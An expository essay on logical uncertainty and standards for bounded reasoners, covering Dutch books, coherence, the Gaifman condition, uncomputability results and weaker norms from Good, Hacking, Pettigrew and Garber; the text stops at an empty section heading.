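# Logical uncertainty and the logical induction criterion as a checkable standard for bounded reasoners

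## Uncertainty about questions that reasoning alone can settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that reasoning or computation could settle without any new observation of the world. Someone who knows every instruction in a computer program but has not run it is logically uncertain about its output, and a mathematician with a conjecture and no proof is logically uncertain about whether the conjecture is true. In both cases the answer is fixed, and the person lacks only the time, memory or ingenuity to reach it. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have asked what probabilities a reasoner with limited computing power should assign to such claims. One answer is the logical induction criterion of 2016, a standard for judging how those probabilities change as the reasoner keeps thinking.

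Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish logical uncertainty from the more familiar empirical kind using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker who knows the computer's algorithm may still be unsure of its output. If the input depends on a coin toss the onlooker did not see, reasoning cannot settle the question and someone has to look at the coin. If the computer determines whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, the onlooker can settle the question by computation alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this second kind as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Practical problems usually mix the two. An engineer may be unsure what load a bridge will carry and also unsure what the equations imply for that load.

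People often give probabilities to fixed mathematical facts, even though doing so may look like a category mistake. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit of pi at position 10^100 (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Most people would give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, although nothing random is involved. Similarly, someone who has not yet tested a large number N for divisors can give it a probability of roughly 1 in ln N of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a thousand-digit number, this is about 1 in 2,300. Mathematicians seldom write such probabilities down, but *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) points out that anyone who finds a theorem surprising must have thought it implausible beforehand.

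The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how this kind of uncertainty ends. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts it at roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. By the next day, the organisation that develops Lean had run the check and declared the proof correct. Reasoning had ended a century and a half of uncertainty without any new measurements.

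### Sentences, axioms and theorems

In logic, a sentence is a statement in a formal language that is exact enough to be true or false, such as "91 is prime". Axioms are the sentences a reasoner accepts from the start. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof, and refuting a sentence means proving its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine must be able to recognise the axioms and check the rules, so verifying a finished proof is routine even if the proof was hard to find.

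Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. It covers addition, multiplication, and the principle of induction, which says that if something holds for 0, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for one number, then it holds for every number. Peano arithmetic can express claims about computer programs because arithmetic can encode each step of a computation. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) gives the example of a claim that an operating system's scheduler will never deadlock. If a program halts with a certain output, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, and the proof is essentially a transcript of the run.

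Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. Logicians call them independent of those axioms, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that they exist for any consistent system (one in which no sentence and its negation are both provable) containing a modest amount of arithmetic. Independence is relative to the system. Adding an independent sentence as an axiom makes it provable, but the enlarged system has independent sentences of its own.

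The axioms settle the digit of pi at position 10^100, but nobody can finish the calculation. A reasoner who has searched for a proof and found none cannot in general tell whether the axioms leave the question open or settle it through a calculation too long to finish.

### How long an answer takes

A question is computable if some program answers it correctly on every input after finitely many steps. A program can list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic by running through every possible proof, but no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it will appear on the list. Someone watching for a particular sentence will eventually see it if it is a theorem, but if it isn't, they can never learn that by waiting.

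Computability also puts no limit on the number of steps, which makes it a poor guide to what anyone can find out. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the number of steps matters to philosophy as well as to engineering. The usual dividing line between feasible and infeasible procedures is polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on a problem of size n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. With n = 100 and a billion steps a second, n² steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second, while 2^n steps, an example of exponential growth, take about 40 trillion years.

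The same arithmetic explains why a short proof can be hard to find. There are 2^1000 strings of a thousand zeros and ones, and according to Aaronson, a computer that tried them all as candidate proofs would still be running after the stars had burned out. So a theorem may have a one-page proof that nobody can find by brute-force search.

Polynomial time is a rough measure of feasibility. A procedure that takes n^10000 steps counts as efficient even though it is useless, and one that takes 1.00000001^n steps counts as inefficient even though it might work very well. Aaronson defends the measure because it has matched practice often enough, and because a polynomial-time program that calls another one still runs in polynomial time. The logical induction criterion uses polynomial time because it is convenient in much the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a stricter limit would produce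 reasoners that run faster but are less capable.

### A digit of pi and a slow program

A laptop can settle the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" when n is small, but a few symbols can name a position that no computer will reach. Eurasia Review's *Pi* reports that Backblaze and StorageReview released a calculation of 314 trillion digits in March 2026, and position 10^100 is more than 10^85 times further out. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, Ack, which grows extremely fast, to name an endless supply of such positions. In the usual definition, Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2) and Ack(3,3) are 3, 7 and 61, and Ack(4,4) is too large to write out in digits. The sentence "digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7" stays short for all of these values of n.

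A sensible reasoner gives each of these hard-to-reach sentences a probability of about 10% until it finds a shortcut or finishes the computation. The 10% is based on a pattern in similar cases and the lack of better evidence, not on any known theorem. Mathematicians suspect that pi is normal, meaning that in the long run every block of digits occurs as often as any other block of the same length, but they have not proved it. Someone who is almost sure for no reason that the digit at position 10^100 is a 9 is reasoning badly, even if it turns out to be a 9.

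The second example, also from Garrabrant and colleagues, is a program that takes a number n, runs for a very long time, and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The axioms prove this for each individual n, since running the program on that n supplies the proof, but they do not prove that it holds for every n.

Gödel's theorem gives a way to build such a program. His method produces an independent sentence of the form "every number has property F", where a program can check F for any one number. Our program runs this check on n, then prints the remainder of n on division by 3 if n passes and 9 if n fails. If the axioms are consistent, our program never prints 9, but the axioms cannot prove this. Adding idle steps can make it as slow as we like.

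After seeing a thousand runs of the program end in 0, 1 or 2, a reasonable observer expects the same of the next run long before it finishes. The observer's confidence should approach certainty because the pattern has no exceptions, whereas a good reasoner's probability for a digit of pi should stay near 10% because that pattern is only a frequency. Some constraints apply even to an observer with no idea what the program will print. For example, the program can't output both 0 and 1 on input 7, so the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to no more than 100% even before anyone has run it on 7.

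### Probabilities as prices

A "10% belief" is usually defined through betting. If a share pays $1 when a sentence is true and nothing when it is false, a reasoner who will buy or sell the share at 10 cents treats the sentence as 10% likely. This definition does not depend on chance, so it applies to a sentence about a digit of pi as well as to one about a coin.

Prices can also be used to test whether beliefs fit together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone values a share in a sentence at 51 cents and a share in its negation at 51 cents too. If a bookmaker sells this person both shares at those prices, the buyer pays $1.02 for a pair that is certain to pay exactly $1, and loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The encyclopedia's longer entry, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*,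 explains that prices that break the laws of probability always allow a Dutch book, and that prices that obey them never do, given suitable limits on the bets.

Suppose a reasoner is betting on a digit of pi that it has not computed, and it prices a $1 share in each of the ten possible values at 12 cents. A bookmaker can sell it all ten shares for $1.20 and pay out $1, without knowing the digit. If the reasoner instead prices each share at a reasonable 10 cents, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can buy the winning share for 10 cents and make 90 cents. The reasoner was bound to lose that bet, because mathematics had already fixed the digit, but it had no way of seeing this. The classical theory still counts this as a sure loss, and so requires a reasoner to be certain of every theorem.

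The money in a Dutch book is best understood as a way to show that a set of beliefs contains a conflict and how large it is. A Dutch book doesn't predict financial ruin, because real people can refuse to bet and may never meet a clever bookmaker.

### Proving a design and testing a record

One way to find out whether a reasoner's probabilities meet an exact standard is to try to prove from the text of its program that they do. Engineers do this with ordinary software when they write a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do, and prove that the code satisfies it. Lean began as a tool for this work before mathematicians took it up. In their main theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities produced by an algorithm they describe meet their criterion. The proof covers every day of an endless run, including the days that nobody will ever compute.

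The alternative is to examine a record of the program's outputs without looking inside it. This requires no knowledge of the design, which is a great advantage when the design is secret or too complicated to analyse. But a record is finite, and what it can show depends on the standard. If the standard is "always output 0, 1 or 2", a single output of 5 proves a breach, but a million good outputs don't prove that the next one will comply. For normality, a finite record of digits can prove neither that a number is normal nor that it isn't. By April 2026 a search had found all ten trillion possible 13-digit blocks within about the first 294.4 trillion digits of pi, but, as Eurasia Review notes, this does not prove that pi is normal. No finite stretch of digits could prove the opposite either, since any opening stretch, however lopsided, can continue into a normal number.

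A proof about a program applies only to the program as written. It does not cover a running system that differs from the text, or one that nobody can describe exactly enough to reason about.

### Three questions for any standard

These distinctions lead to three questions that one can put to any proposed standard for beliefs about logic.

1. Can a computable reasoner meet it?
2. If a reasoner breaches it, can someone detect the breach in finite time?
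3. Does it rule out plainly bad beliefs?

Deciding what counts as good reasoning about such questions takes some judgement. It is plainly bad to be nearly certain about an unknown digit, or to give 100% probability to each of two mutually exclusive outputs. Opinions differ about less obvious cases. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that writers on the subject have wanted from a good reasoner, and observe that no computable method can have all of them.

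A standard for a reasoner's beliefs can exclude every bad belief and still be impossible for any program to meet. One such standard requires a price of $1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and $0 for every false one. Breaches are often obvious, because any price strictly between $0 and $1 is one. But a program that met the standard could be used to list every truth of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

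The standard at the other end is that the prices of a sentence and its negation must add up to $1. A program can meet it by pricing every sentence at 50 cents, and anyone can spot a violation by adding two prices. It also allows a reasoner to price each of the ten possible values of a digit of pi at 50 cents, for a total of $5 for a set of shares that pays $1.

A third possibility is to require only that the price of every theorem eventually approach $1. A simple program can meet this requirement by pricing every sentence at $0, searching through all proofs, and raising a sentence's price to $1 when it finds a proof. The requirement runs into trouble on the second and third questions. A reasoner could price "1 + 1 = 2" at $0 for the first million days without violating it, because the price might still rise later.

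## Why coherent probabilities require knowing every theorem

The classical standard requires beliefs to obey the laws of probability. A reasoner who meets it is certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. No computer program can meet this standard for a language that contains arithmetic.

### The laws of probability for sentences

Write P(A) for the probability that a reasoner gives to a sentence A. Apart from the requirement that no probability is negative, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, need only two laws:

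1. If logic alone guarantees that A is true, then P(A) = 1.
2. If logic guarantees that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The more familiar rules follow from these two. Exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Since P(not A) is not negative, P(A) is at most 1.

It also follows that if A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). In that case A and "not B" cannot both be true, so by the second law, P(A or not B) = P(A) + P(not B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B). This total cannot exceed 1, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). For example, a share in "N is divisible by 6" should never cost more than a share in "N is even".

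Now let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be any theorem. In logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and the two sentences need not be related. Since B has a proof, "1 + 1 = 2 implies B" has one too, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the 87,653rd digit of pi. If it is a 7, a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace the observation back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Good, Hacking and others proposed weaker laws in response.

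The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions of the first law cover only tautologies, which are sentences such as "A or not A" that are true because of their connectives alone. Even under this weaker law, a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of every theorem. A proof of B uses finitely many axioms. If each has probability 1, the probability that any is false is 0, so they all hold with probability 1. If the axioms include the logical rules for "every" and "some", as they do in Garrabrant and colleagues' setup, then "if all these axioms hold, then B" is a tautology. B therefore also has probability 1, and the reasoner can avoid this only by doubting an axiom.

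A reasoner is coherent if it obeys both laws and gives probability 1 to every theorem of the axioms it accepts. Yuan describes coherent probabilities in terms of models, the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. The reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over the models, and P(A) is the weight of the models in which A is true. Theorems hold in every model, so they get probability 1. A coherent reasoner can be unsure only about independent sentences, which hold in some models and fail in others. It can change its mind by accepting a new axiom, but it can't learn anything by thinking longer, because it already believes everything it could prove.

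### A theorem at 10 cents

Suppose a reasoner has not yet tested 1,000,003 for divisors. About 7% of numbers of that size are prime, and about 14% of the odd ones are, so the reasoner prices a $1 share in "1,000,003 is prime" at 10 cents. The number is in fact prime. The proof is a tedious check that no number from 2 to 1,000 divides it. A bookmaker who has done the check makes two trades with the reasoner:

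- The bookmaker buys 100 shares in "1,000,003 is prime" for $10.
- The bookmaker sells 100 shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for $100.

Both sentences are true, so each set of shares pays $100 and the payments cancel out. The bookmaker keeps the $90 difference between the prices. The first trade alone would have made the same profit, but the second shows which rule the prices break. "1 + 1 = 2" implies "1,000,003 is prime", so it should not cost more, yet it costs ten times as much.

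The bookmaker in an ordinary Dutch book does not need to know arithmetic facts of this kind. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) describes a bookmaker who sees a "credence spreadsheet", a list of claims with the agent's degree of belief in each, and has no other information about the world. If the spreadsheet shows 51% for a sentence and 51% for its negation, the bookmaker can see the mistake at once. But the bookmaker can't see that an entry of 10% for "1,000,003 is prime" is a mistake without doing the divisions.

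The classical theory still counts the bet on 1,000,003 as a sure loss, and it treats a bet on an uncomputed digit of pi the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues, citing Eells, call this standard implausibly strong, since a bookmaker can guarantee the reasoner a loss by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

### Why no formula can define probabilities based on truth

The reasoner would have kept its $90 if it had done a thousand divisions. But some versions of coherence are impossible to achieve with any amount of computing power.

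The philosopher Hilary Putnam set two conditions for an inductive logic, a system that assigns probabilities to sentences to model reasoning from evidence. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be within reach of what he called a "learning machine". In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that the two conditions conflict once the language contains arithmetic.

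In a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, arithmetic is about the ordinary whole numbers, and every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 whether or not anyone can prove it. They wanted to study uncertainty about empirical claims and treated arithmetic as background. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities. This is worse than being uncomputable, because a formula can define many things that no program can compute, such as the set of programs that eventually halt.

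The proof relies on Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A formula can apply to sentences because each sentence has a code number. If such a formula existed, one could use it to construct a sentence equivalent to "the formula does not hold for this sentence's own code number". That sentence would be true if and only if it was false, which is a contradiction.

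Suppose a formula defined the probabilities by giving, for each sentence and each n, a fraction within 1/2^n of the sentence's probability. Another formula could then express "this sentence has probability 1" by stating that, for every n, the nth fraction is within 1/2^n of 1. In this framework, an arithmetic sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is true, so the new formula would pick out the true arithmetic sentences, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

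Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem and proposed requiring a formula to define only the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", because these determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language. The proposal does not help with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the arithmetic sentences themselves.

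### The Gaifman condition

Mercier and colleagues show that requiring probability 1 only for theorems, and not for every truth, is not a sufficient repair if the reasoner must also satisfy the Gaifman condition, which Gaifman proposed in 1964. Under this condition, the probability that every number has property F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to n have it. The reasoner's beliefs about the instances therefore determine its belief in the general claim.

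The condition is attractive because it allows a reasoner to generalise from examples. Suppose a reasoner gives a general claim a probability of 0.2, then learns that the first n instances hold. Its new probability for the claim is 0.2 divided by the probability it originally gave to those n instances all holding. If the original probability of the instances falls towards 0.2 as n grows, the new probability of the claim approaches 1. If it levels off at 0.5, the new probability never rises above 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is the probability the reasoner originally gave to every instance holding while the general claim is false. Hutter and colleagues prove that a reasoner can confirm a general claim in this way exactly when the Gaifman condition holds for the claim and its starting probability is above zero.

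In arithmetic, the Gaifman condition forces a coherent reasoner to be certain of some claims that the axioms do not prove. The slow program described earlier always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms prove this only for each input separately. Since each instance is a theorem, a coherent reasoner gives every finite batch of instances probability 1 from the start. The Gaifman condition then forces it to give the general claim probability 1 too. The same argument applies to every true claim of the form "every number has property F" if a program can check F for any one number.

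The argument also extends to more complicated sentences. The twin prime conjecture says that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. If such a pair exists for a particular n, it proves the claim for that n, so the claim has probability 1. If no such pair exists, the claim's negation is a true general claim of the kind just discussed, so the claim has probability 0. The Gaifman condition then gives the whole conjecture probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

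Mercier and colleagues repeat this argument for sentences with more and more layers of "for every" and "there is", which shows that every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. Tarski's theorem then applies as before. They also prove that the Gaifman condition holds in any framework where sentences can only be about the ordinary numbers, so anyone who wants definable probabilities has to give up that restriction too.

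### Probabilities based on proof

If a reasoner drops the Gaifman condition and needs to be certain only of theorems, a formula can define coherent probabilities. Mercier and colleagues use a standard construction. They list all the sentences of arithmetic and start a collection that contains just the axioms. They then go through the list, adding each sentence unless the collection so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. The final collection is consistent and complete, meaning that for each sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation. If the reasoner prices every sentence in the collection at $1 and every other sentence at $0, its prices are coherent.

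A program cannot follow these instructions directly, because failing to find a refutation never proves that none exists. It can guess instead, by adding each sentence provisionally and continuing to look for refutations. When it finds one, it reverses its decision on that sentence and starts again on all the later ones. Its guesses about the first ten sentences can change at most 1,023 times, but no program can work out in general when the last change has happened. Quantities like these are called limit computable, meaning that a program can approach them by revising its guesses, but with no computable bound on when the guesses become accurate.

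These prices are a poor model of good reasoning because they leave no uncertainty, even about sentences that the axioms don't settle. Mercier and colleagues build several complete collections from different starting assumptions, then average them, for example with weights of 30% and 70%, to get more moderate probabilities. The averages are still coherent and limit computable, and the reasoner can now learn from new evidence. But Mercier and colleagues still consider limit computable probabilities useless in practice, because nobody can tell how close the current guess is to the final value.

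Logicians rank quantities by how hard they are to define. The quantities ranked just below the limit computable ones are those that a program can approach from one side only, with either lower bounds or upper bounds. Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent probabilities over arithmetic are this easy to approach. One-sided bounds would be enough to compute the probabilities, because P(A) = 1 − P(not A), so a lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A. It is therefore enough to show that no program can compute coherent probabilities to arbitrary accuracy.

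Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities to any desired accuracy. We could then use it to build a complete collection of sentences by going through a list of all sentences and accepting each one or its negation, keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences positive. Say the sentences accepted so far have a joint probability of 0.06, and the next sentence on the list is A. The probability that they all hold with A and the probability that they all hold with "not A" add up to 0.06, so at least one is 0.03 or more. Computing both to within 0.01 is enough to find one that is above zero, and we accept A or "not A" accordingly.

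If we carry on like this forever, every finite part of the collection has positive probability. The axioms can't refute any finite part, since anything they refute has probability 0. So the collection is complete and consistent, and a program can determine what belongs to it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a collection.

Allowing the reasoner a margin of error does not help much. For any program that outputs a price for every sentence, we can write a second program, Contrary, that computes the first program's price for the sentence "Contrary prints 0". (A standard programming trick lets a program refer to itself like this.) Contrary prints 1 if that price is above 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. A transcript of the run proves which it printed, so the coherent price of the sentence is $0 in the first case and $1 in the second. Every computable reasoner therefore misprices at least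 one sentence by 50 cents or more, and anyone can find the mistake by running Contrary.

### Generalising in the limit

Limit computable probabilities can be coherent, so one might hope that they can also satisfy the most useful part of the Gaifman condition. This part requires the reasoner to eventually become certain of every true claim of the form "every number has property F", where a program can check F for any one number. It adds no requirements for more complicated sentences.

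Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that this has a serious drawback. If a computable reasoner's probabilities converge in this way and have some plausible coherence properties, then it must give arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit to some short true sentences of the next level of complexity, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that...". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released their work in *New report* (2014), which summarises the result.

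For example, the sentence "program Q halts on every input" has this form, because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which Q stops. If the sentence is false, Q runs forever on some input. The claim that Q never stops on that input is then true, and a program can check it step by step, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. The reasoner's probability that Q halts on every input must then go to zero.

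Suppose that whenever the sentence was true, its probability ended up above some fixed floor, such as 1%. We could then identify in the limit exactly which programs halt on every input by watching which side of the floor the probabilities settled on. Computability theory shows that no program can do this, even with unlimited revisions. So for any floor, however low, some program halts on every input even though the reasoner ends up giving this a probability below the floor.

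Hutter and colleagues constructed probabilities that satisfy the Gaifman condition and give a positive probability to a wide range of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's result as proof that no program can approximate these probabilities, even in the limit. For their own algorithm, they gave up the Gaifman condition but kept computability, coherence in the limit, and the requirement that the reasoner never become completely certain of anything without a proof. Such a reasoner can become confident that the next run of the slow program will print 0, 1 or 2 without ever becoming certain that every run will.

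### Checking a finite list of prices

Checking coherence can be hard even without arithmetic. Suppose a reasoner assigns probabilities to only a few propositional sentences, which combine simple statements using "and", "or" and "not". In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) studied how hard it is to tell whether such probabilities are coherent. They begin with an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which A has probability 0.8, B has probability 0.3 and "if A then B" has probability 0.6. These probabilities are incoherent. The probability that A is true and B is false must be at least 0.5, and "if A then B" is false in exactly those cases, so its probability is at most 0.5.

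There are 2^n ways to assign true or false to n simple statements, which is about 10^15 cases for 50 statements. The prices are coherent if there is a way to distribute a total weight of 1 over these cases so that each sentence's price equals the total weight of the cases where it is true. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's shows that this is possible exactly when a bookmaker cannot make a Dutch book.

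Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if suitable weights exist for a list of m prices, some set of suitable weights uses at most m + 1 of the cases. Anyone who finds these weights can quickly convince others that the prices are coherent. This puts the problem in NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the weights may be much harder, because the problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP.

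The problem stays NP-complete even if each sentence contains at most two simple statements or their negations, joined by "or". This is surprising because a computer can quickly determine whether such sentences can all be true together. The proof uses another NP-complete problem, deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. For each point, the proof prices "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue" at a third of a dollar each. It sets a price of $1 for every sentence that forbids a point from having two colours or two connected points from sharing one.

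If the network has a valid colouring, these prices are coherent, because they result from putting a third of the weight on that colouring and a third on each of the two colourings made by rotating the colours. Conversely, if the prices are coherent, every case with positive weight is a valid colouring. A fast test for coherence would therefore also be a fast test for whether a network can be coloured. Some lists are easier to test. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for two-statement sentences whose connections form no loops.

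A bookmaker can write down a Dutch book against incoherent prices as a short list of stakes, but confirming that the reasoner loses money in every case may mean checking an enormous number of cases. Checking consistency is harder still if the reasoner's constraints multiply probabilities together, as comparisons of conditional probabilities can require. Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues (2025) report in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

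No method can determine whether prices on sentences of arithmetic are coherent in every case, however long it runs. If a list has only one entry, a sentence priced at 10 cents, the price is coherent exactly when the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof or refutation if the price is incoherent, but if the price is coherent, the search will run forever without confirming it.

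## Standards that excuse ignorance of unproved theorems

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage complained that someone betting on a remote digit of pi must compute it first to comply with the classical theory, even if the computation costs more than the bet could win. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he wanted a probability theory that accounts for the resources that thinking uses. Others have tried to write the laws of such a theory. Most of their proposals require a reasoner to obey the laws of probability only as far as it has reasoned. A program can meet such standards, but they permit some very bad beliefs about anything the reasoner hasn't worked out yet.

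### Reasonable until a contradiction turns up

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) starts from comparisons of how strongly a person believes things, such as believing more strongly that it will rain tomorrow than that the roof will collapse. He calls a set of comparisons reasonable if applying logic and the laws of probability to it never leads to a contradiction, where one belief is both stronger and weaker than another. Good treats a set as reasonable until a contradiction appears, and then the person may have to withdraw a comparison.

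Someone may be surer that 1 + 1 = 2 than that 1,000,003 is prime. In practice, Good allows this comparison until the person finishes the divisions that show 1,000,003 is prime. Read strictly, Good's definition is about as demanding as coherence. As with coherence, a search can find a violation but cannot confirm every set of comparisons that satisfies the definition. A program can follow Good's provisional version, which only requires revising comparisons after finding a violation.

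### Laws that depend on what the reasoner knows

Ian Hacking turned a similar idea into explicit laws in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). Eells, in "Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence" (1990), explains the change by rewriting the two classical laws in terms of possibility. A has probability 1 if "not A" is impossible, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B if "A and B" is impossible. In the classical theory, "possible" means logically possible, but Hacking uses it to mean personally possible. A sentence is personally possible for anyone who does not know that it is false, so a reasoner has to give A probability 1 only if it knows A.

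This helps only if "know" has a narrow meaning. Hacking allows that someone can know p, know "if p then q", and know the rule for inferring q from them, yet not know q because they have never made the inference. If people automatically knew whatever follows by such steps from what they already know, anyone who knew the axioms would know every theorem.

Hacking defends his laws with a revised Dutch book argument in which the bookmaker may know no more than the reasoner. The bookmaker who made $90 on 1,000,003 had done the divisions, so that bet no longer counts against the reasoner. Eells thinks this restriction excuses too much, because if a reasoner has not noticed a conflict among its prices, no eligible bookmaker has noticed it either. In effect, Hacking asks only that reasoners not know they are incoherent, so a reasoner can meet the standard more easily by thinking less.

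### A program that prints both 0 and 1

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops Hacking's idea using worlds. Each world marks every sentence under discussion as true or false. A world is personally possible if the reasoner has not ruled it out by observation, proof or any other kind of thinking, even if it is logically impossible. The reasoner's probabilities must be a weighted average of the personally possible worlds. De Finetti's theorem still holds, so these are exactly the probabilities that avoid a sure betting loss across those worlds.

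We can apply this to the slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, using three sentences:

- A: the program prints 0 on input 7.
- B: the program prints 1 on input 7.
- C: A or B.

Pettigrew works through a case with the same structure, using three sentences, A, B and C. Before the reasoner notices how they are related, there are eight worlds, one for each way of marking the sentences true or false, and any three probabilities pass. The reasoner could give A 90% and C 5%. Once it notices that C means "A or B", four worlds remain. C must then be at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than the sum of their probabilities. Once the reasoner also notices that A and B can't both be true, three worlds remain, and the probability of C must equal that sum.

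The reasoner breaks no rule if it gives all three sentences a probability of 100% while four worlds remain. In one of those worlds, the program prints both 0 and 1 on input 7, and the reasoner has put all its probability on that world. It will pay $2 for a share in A and a share in B, although the two shares together can't pay out more than $1. It may do this until it rules out the impossible world.

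Pettigrew also gives a version of the argument based on accuracy, which condemns a set of probabilities if some alternative is more accurate in every personally possible world. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and add up the results. Compare the reasoner above with one that gives A and B 50% each and C 100%:

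| What the program prints on input 7 | Penalty for 100%, 100%, 100% | Penalty for 50%, 50%, 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| both 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second reasoner does better in every case that can really happen. The first escapes condemnation only because of the last row.

The reasoner can easily see that a program can't print two different outputs on one input, so it might not get away with this for long. Patterns across many runs are a more serious problem. After a thousand runs that print 0, 1 or 2, a reasoner can still price "the next run will print 9" at 90 cents until that run ends, because nothing it has proved rules out a 9. Under the weaker laws, it doesn't have to know the output or learn anything from the first thousand runs.

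The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci has objected that norms like Pettigrew's are empty, because any sentence might be false for all somebody knows. Pettigrew, who teaches logic, replies with his own case. He has checked a formula with a truth table and so ruled out every world in which it is false. If some lapse left him only 50% sure of it, he would be violating the norm. So violations are possible, but an outsider who saw only the 50% could not tell a lapse from ordinary ignorance without knowing what the reasoner had already worked out.

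### Old evidence and new proofs

Long before Einstein's theory of general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. Einstein's theory explained the drift, and scientists took this as strong evidence for the theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this raises a problem for the classical Bayesian theory of evidence, which counts evidence E as support for a theory T if P(T given E) is higher than P(T). If E is already certain, the two probabilities are equal, so E gives T no support. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

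In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber proposed that the new evidence in such cases is the discovery that T implies E. A classical reasoner would already have known this, so Garber uses a language in which "T implies E" is a simple statement with no internal structure. The reasoner must be certain of every tautology in this language and must obey a rule that gives "implies" some of its usual meaning: P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B"). It can still be unsure whether T implies E, and can become more confident in T when it learns that it does. Pettigrew explains that the weaker statement "T is false or E is true" could not serve as the new evidence, because someone certain of E is already certain of that statement.

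Garber proved that learning that T implies E can raise the probability of T, but not that it should. Richard Jeffrey gave conditions under which it must. One is that learning that T implies either E or its negation, without learning which, does not lower the probability of T. Eells argues that this condition fails in plausible cases. Suppose a physicist gives T a probability of 60% and thinks T is as likely to imply the wrong drift for Mercury as the right one. If T implies the right drift, the physicist will raise its probability to 90%. If T implies the wrong drift, it is false, and its probability falls to 0%. Learning only that T implies one or the other would then lower its probability to 45%, the average of the two. Jeffrey's condition fails, yet learning that T implies the right drift still raises its probability from 60% to 90%.

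Eells objects more broadly that Garber requires both too much and too little. The reasoner must be certain of tautologies too long for anyone to recognise, but it may doubt "for all x, if x is red then x is red", because Garber's example language treats this as a simple statement. A richer language would have the same problem, since every language has some very complicated logical truths and leaves out some very easy ones.

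Garber's standard does well on the first two questions. A program can use truth tables to find acceptable prices for a finite list of sentences, and an outsider who knows which statements count as simple can use them to find mistakes, though both tasks may take a very long time. The standard does poorly on the third question. "The program prints 0 on input 7" and "the program prints 1 on input 7" are both simple statements, so the standard lets a reasoner give both 100% until it learns that one implies that the other is false.

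### Which ignorance deserves an excuse

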